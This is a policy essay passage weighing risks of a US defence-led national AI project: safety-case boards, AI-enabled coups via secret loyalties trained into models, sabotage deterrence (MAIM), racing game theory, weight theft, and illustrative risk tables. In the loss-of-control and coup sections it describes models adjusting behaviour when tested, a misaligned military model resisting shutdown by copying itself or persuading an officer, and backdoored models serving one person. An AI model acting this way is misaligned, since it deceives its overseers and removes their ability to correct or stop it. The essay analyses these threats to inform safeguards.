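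The board would be made up of civilians with technical expertise, and Congress would give it the legal power to block a larger training run or the use of a new model inside the project. At several checkpoints, including before training begins and before the model gets access to new systems, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the next step is acceptably safe. The project would not proceed without a convincing case. Nuclear reactor designers must similarly show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

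Hastings-Woodhouse also wants one team to audit the safety work and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Staff could challenge decisions anonymously through a representative. The remaining protections are a group to plan for crises with other countries, research into how to verify an international agreement, and limits on using AI to speed up the project's own research. She thinks a watertight safety case for a very advanced model may not be possible in time, so the project should expect long pauses.

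Hastings-Woodhouse wants the technical experts to have binding votes because the Manhattan Project's scientists had no such power. In 1945 four physicists helped a committee that advised the president on nuclear policy, without being full members. Many project scientists opposed using the bomb on Japan and said so in a report and a petition, but nobody had to follow their advice.

Congress would have to write these protections into law, because otherwise Hegseth's waiver board could set them aside, and the leaders of a rushed project would be tempted to ask it to. Even a statutory board might give in to pressure. If the president chose its members and told them that China was three months behind, they could approve a doubtful safety case without breaking any rule.

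Most of these protections would also work without a state project. Congress could require companies to let junior staff halt a training run and create an independent board to approve the largest runs. Only the ability to stop everyone at once with a single order is hard to reproduce, though a regulator that could suspend training across the industry would come close.

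## How a defence-led project could end in catastrophe

Weak safeguards lead to catastrophe only if something goes wrong that stronger ones would have prevented. Barnett and Scher describe what could go wrong in their US National Project scenario. The US government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development, perhaps by merging the laboratories or backing one of them, and tries to hold other countries back. The project then uses AI systems to do AI research, to try to build superintelligence. It would use the superintelligence to seek a military advantage that no other country could resist, and use that advantage to control dangerous AI elsewhere.

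They list seven ways a defence-led project could fail. It might lose its lead to China, run short of computing power, or build a superintelligence that still couldn't prevent a nuclear counterattack. These three failures would disappoint the project's backers but wouldn't necessarily hurt anyone else. The four dangerous failures are misaligned AI, an authoritarian power grab, war, and the spread of dangerous abilities to terrorists or hostile states.

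### Losing control of a system built in a hurry

Suppose the project has a model that can do most of its researchers' work. Officials hear that China is close behind, so they let thousands of copies design the next model, and the staff can check only a little of what the copies write. The new model passes every safety test, but it could still be unsafe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

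Commanders then connect the model to military networks, where it plans operations, manages supplies and looks for weaknesses in enemy computers. This gives it passwords and computing power. If its goals differ from the commanders' goals, it also has a reason to resist being switched off, since it could do little to achieve them afterwards. It might copy itself to other machines or persuade an officer that shutting it down would lose a battle.

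The best time to prevent a catastrophe is before the project connects a new model to weapons or outside networks. The project could refuse to start a larger training run without a convincing safety case, and could keep a new model on an isolated network with no access to weapons. Barnett and Scher also suggest that a project seeking a military advantage should aim for one specific capability, because that might not require a superintelligence.

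Shutting off a model becomes much harder once an army depends on it. The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. It could have cut the model off faster in an emergency, but units would have lost a tool they were using in a war. A commander who saw only ambiguous signs of danger would be reluctant to accept that loss.

AI researchers disagree about how likely a model is to seek power in this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of respondents gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Even if it did, the people in charge might notice its behaviour in time to prevent a catastrophe.

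A company that automated its research in the same hurry could also lose control of its AI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no military access, but the Pentagon already runs companies' models on classified networks. A defence-led project might connect its model to more military systems, and sooner, because it wouldn't have to negotiate a contract first.

### A seizure of power from inside the project

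The plotters of an ordinary coup need soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, officers of the elite Soviet units that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

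A head of government might openly order the project to build military AI that obeys him personally. A secret loyalty would be harder to deal with. Someone with access to training could teach a model to follow the law in almost all circumstances but to serve one person when a particular opportunity arose. If the project then used that model to help train its successor, the successor and later models could inherit the loyalty. The armed forces might eventually adopt one of these models, with only the plotter knowing about its loyalty.

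The plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed in their barracks. Davidson and colleagues also warn that project leaders could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan the coup, hack their opponents or design weapons.

The best defence against a secret loyalty is a separate team that can inspect the training data and test each model before it helps build another. This defence is incomplete because testers can't try every situation that might trigger the hidden behaviour. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that one compromised model couldn't control everything. Keeping human soldiers in the units that protect the government would leave a last chance to stop a coup.

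A coup is unlawful, so a model that refused to join one would meet Hegseth's "any lawful use" standard. Refusals would still be awkward for the Pentagon, because the model might have to judge whether an order was lawful in the middle of an operation, when the Pentagon most fears a refusal. The Pentagon also has reason to worry about its suppliers, since a company insider could train a secret loyalty into a model.

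A reader's comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* connects this danger with loss of control. People attempting a coup would have to trust their AI systems with a great deal of power, and couldn't easily ask other people to help supervise those systems. If the systems were misaligned, the plotters would have made it much easier for the AI to take power itself.

A chief executive could plant a secret loyalty too, but would still have to get the compromised models into the armed forces and then use them to take command. A president already has legal command. A single national project would also eliminate competing developers, whose models might have helped to expose the plot. Barnett and Scher agree that several companies may make a power grab less likely than one project would, but they aren't sure, partly because a would-be ruler could still use methods such as extortion.

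### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival government might attack a project because it expected the project to succeed. Foreign officials could fear that the United States would use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their country's survival, a possibility that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". They might also fear that the United States would lose control of the AI it built.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this fear could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could start by spying and secretly corrupting a training run,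 then move on to open cyberattacks on power stations or missile strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would not try. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. Barnett and Scher mention Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons when the sabotage began, and North Korea may not have had any either, depending on when the operations against it started. Attacking data centres in China or the United States would be much riskier because both countries have nuclear weapons.

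A rival also has to notice a dangerous project and stop it while sabotage would still work. Suppose its intelligence officers need eight weeks to recognise a forbidden training run and its government needs another four to decide and act. The rival could stop a 100-day run with only about two weeks to spare, but it would be too late to stop a developer that reached the same capability with six weeks of further training on an existing model. This weakness in MAIM is probably growing, because more of the improvement in AI now comes from later-stage training.

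Barnett and Scher also doubt that AI projects would have the right level of security for MAIM. Security would have to stop terrorists from stealing a model but still let in foreign spies and saboteurs. Each attack would show the victim what to fix. Eventually the attacker might run out of covert methods and have to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing.

The United States may not want to leave its AI projects vulnerable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes research on deterring attacks against American AI assets, most of which are privately owned. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a related idea, that rival AI powers could coexist if each credibly threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. But if these threats deterred rivals from sabotaging even dangerous projects, MAIM would no longer deter anyone from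 starting one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to show why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to AI. Let *π* be the chance that a first nuclear strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of acting. Striking makes sense only if victory is worth at least

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

Suppose the value of not striking, *I*, is 1 and the loss from a failed strike, *D*, is 100. A strike with an even chance of success then makes sense only if victory is worth at least 102. If the chance of success, *π*, is 1 per cent, victory has to be worth at least 10,000. Submarines and hidden missiles keep *π* low, so both sides can safely wait. On this argument, waiting would not be safe in a race to AGI, because the loser would have no way to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that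 rivals act before anyone wins, to try to avoid this problem.

The argument depends on AGI giving the winner complete domination. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. If he is right, governments would have less reason to attack, but they might not trust that protection during a crisis.

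Governments could reduce the danger of war by agreeing, before a project begins, on which AI activities would provoke a response, and by letting each other check for them. The Treaty on Open Skies allowed countries to fly over each other's territory to look for military preparations, and Barnett and Scher think similar openness about AI could help. Countries could also dismantle some data centres, so that any project would take longer to become dangerous and rivals would have more time to respond. After an attack, a clear statement that only data centres were targets might prevent a wider war, especially if the centres were far from cities. I wouldn't rely on it, though, because the country under attack would have to believe it very quickly.

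### The contradiction in racing

Supporters of a national project usually say the United States must build superintelligence before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. But if China knows this, it has the same reason to stop an American project as the United States has to pursue it.

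The project might avoid an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have much less need to race. It could try to work in secret, but a very large project would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be close and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. If China can steal the project's work, the United States may not stay ahead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

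Katzke and Futerman extend the argument to loss of control. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up. But rapid progress would also leave researchers the least time to develop methods of control, and losing control of a system able to defeat every other military would be terrible. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, so winning a race meant to protect democracy could end democracy in the United States.

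Governments may not believe in superintelligence strongly enough to go to war over it. China, for example, could take it seriously enough to spend heavily on a rival project but not enough to risk nuclear war to stop an American one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a preventive war over it. But leaders could quickly change their minds if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States has risked nuclear war before, during the Cuban missile crisis. A race would also add to the existing tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

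Katzke and Futerman accept that racing can still be rational for a government that puts its own survival first. In their example, American leaders expect a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. They regard a Chinese success as just as bad as losing control, so they build. An agreement would change their decision if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent. Their decision would also change if they counted a 15 per cent chance that building would lead to an equally disastrous war. The chance of at least one disaster would then be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 per cent, which is higher than the 20 per cent risk of holding back.

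They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Their made-up payoffs are 10 for each country if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 for that country and 0 for the other. (Their table, read in the usual way, gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but their explanation works only if the racer gets it.) If *p* is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

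This result depends heavily on how much a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If it got 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Citizens might prefer mutual restraint while their leaders preferred to win, but Katzke and Futerman largely set that possibility aside by assuming that governments mainly want to survive.

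The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) questions whether governments are racing at all. It summarises a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol, where about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed AGI. Several speakers said companies were driving the race and governments were mostly responding. Participants thought a Manhattan Project for AI would be infeasible and possibly counterproductive. If they were right, a national project could create the race between states that its supporters want to win. The forum's rules kept speakers anonymous, so we can't tell how expert the speaker behind each remark was.

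The Federation of American Scientists also distinguishes escalation *over* AI, such as an attack on a rival's data centres, from escalation *through* AI, such as a crisis that gets worse because military systems give bad advice or act too fast. Escalation through AI doesn't require a national project, since an army could buy the systems from a company. A state that feared it was falling behind might automate part of its nuclear response. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to help it retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders.

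The federation suggests war games, plans for responding if people lose control of an AI system, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. These would be useful whether a company or the government had built the system. They would matter most late in a crisis, when officials might have only hours to work out whether a strange event was an attack, an accident or an AI system acting on its own.

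### Theft followed by misuse

A thief needs little time to copy a model. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, would be a one-terabyte file, small enough for a portable drive. A connection carrying a billion bits a second could send it in a little over two hours. If the project limited all outgoing traffic to a million bits a second, the same transfer would take about 93 days. That would give security staff a good chance of noticing, but it wouldn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a drive.

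The consequences of a theft depend on who steals the model. A rival state could use it to catch up, making the race closer. A terrorist group could remove the safety training and ask for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Terrorists probably couldn't break into a well-protected national project themselves, but they might get the model from a state that had stolen it and guarded it badly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also raises the possibility that a misaligned system could send copies of itself to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

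Nobody can take back a stolen model, so the best chance to stop this is before the copying finishes. Later measures can still prevent some of the harm. A frontier model needs expensive chips to run at a useful speed, and cloud companies could check who rents them. Someone making a biological weapon would also need materials and laboratory work, and Barnett and Scher note that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some of the risk at little cost.

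Theft would work much the same way at a company and would probably be easier. Misuse might not require theft, because Barnett and Scher expect lightly regulated companies to release very capable models openly.

### How much risk a project would add

The following numbers are made up, to show how the disagreements fit together. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a defence-led project forms, and a 0.6 chance that it reaches the frontier if it does. Suppose also that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.10 without a project at the frontier and 0.15 with one. The project then adds

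0.3 × 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.009

to the total risk, or slightly less than one percentage point. Changing one number at a time gives:

| What changes | Project forms | Reaches the frontier | Risk with the project | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | +0.009 |
| A project is unlikely | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | +0.003 |
| A project is very likely | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 | +0.027 |
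| It probably can't catch up | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | +0.003 |
| It certainly catches up | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.15 | +0.015 |
| It is only slightly more dangerous | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.11 | +0.0018 |
| It is much more dangerous | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 | +0.036 |
| It is safer than companies | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.009 |

The most important disagreement is about whether a project would be more dangerous than companies, because the answer determines whether a project would increase or reduce the risk. The other two probabilities, including the probability that Washington starts a project, only affect the size of that increase or reduction.

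The 0.10 and the 0.15 each combine several dangers, and a project could reduce some while increasing others. These invented figures roughly follow the direction of Barnett and Scher's ratings:

| Cause of catastrophe | Companies | Defence-led project |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Seizure of power | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| War | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Theft and misuse | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.15 |

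On these figures, all the extra risk comes from power seizure and war. If Congress and an agreement with China kept the chances of both as low as they would be with companies, the project's total risk would fall to 0.09, slightly lower than if companies led development. If instead better security and a single authority able to stop development halved the chance of losing control, the total would be 0.125, still higher than with companies.

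A person's estimate of the risk from companies also limits how much risk they can think a project would add. Someone who puts the risk from companies at 0.90 can't think a project would raise it by more than 0.10, which adds at most 0.018 in the starting example. But they could think a project would lower the risk a great deal.

The formula also leaves out any risk from a project that never reaches the frontier. China could attack such a project, or start its own in response, before anyone knew that the American one would fail. If a failed project raised the risk by 0.02, that would add 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.0024, to the 0.009.

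An official deciding whether to start a project should leave out the 0.3 chance that one forms, because the decision settles that. The added risk is then 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, plus 0.008 for the chance that the project fails but still provokes China.
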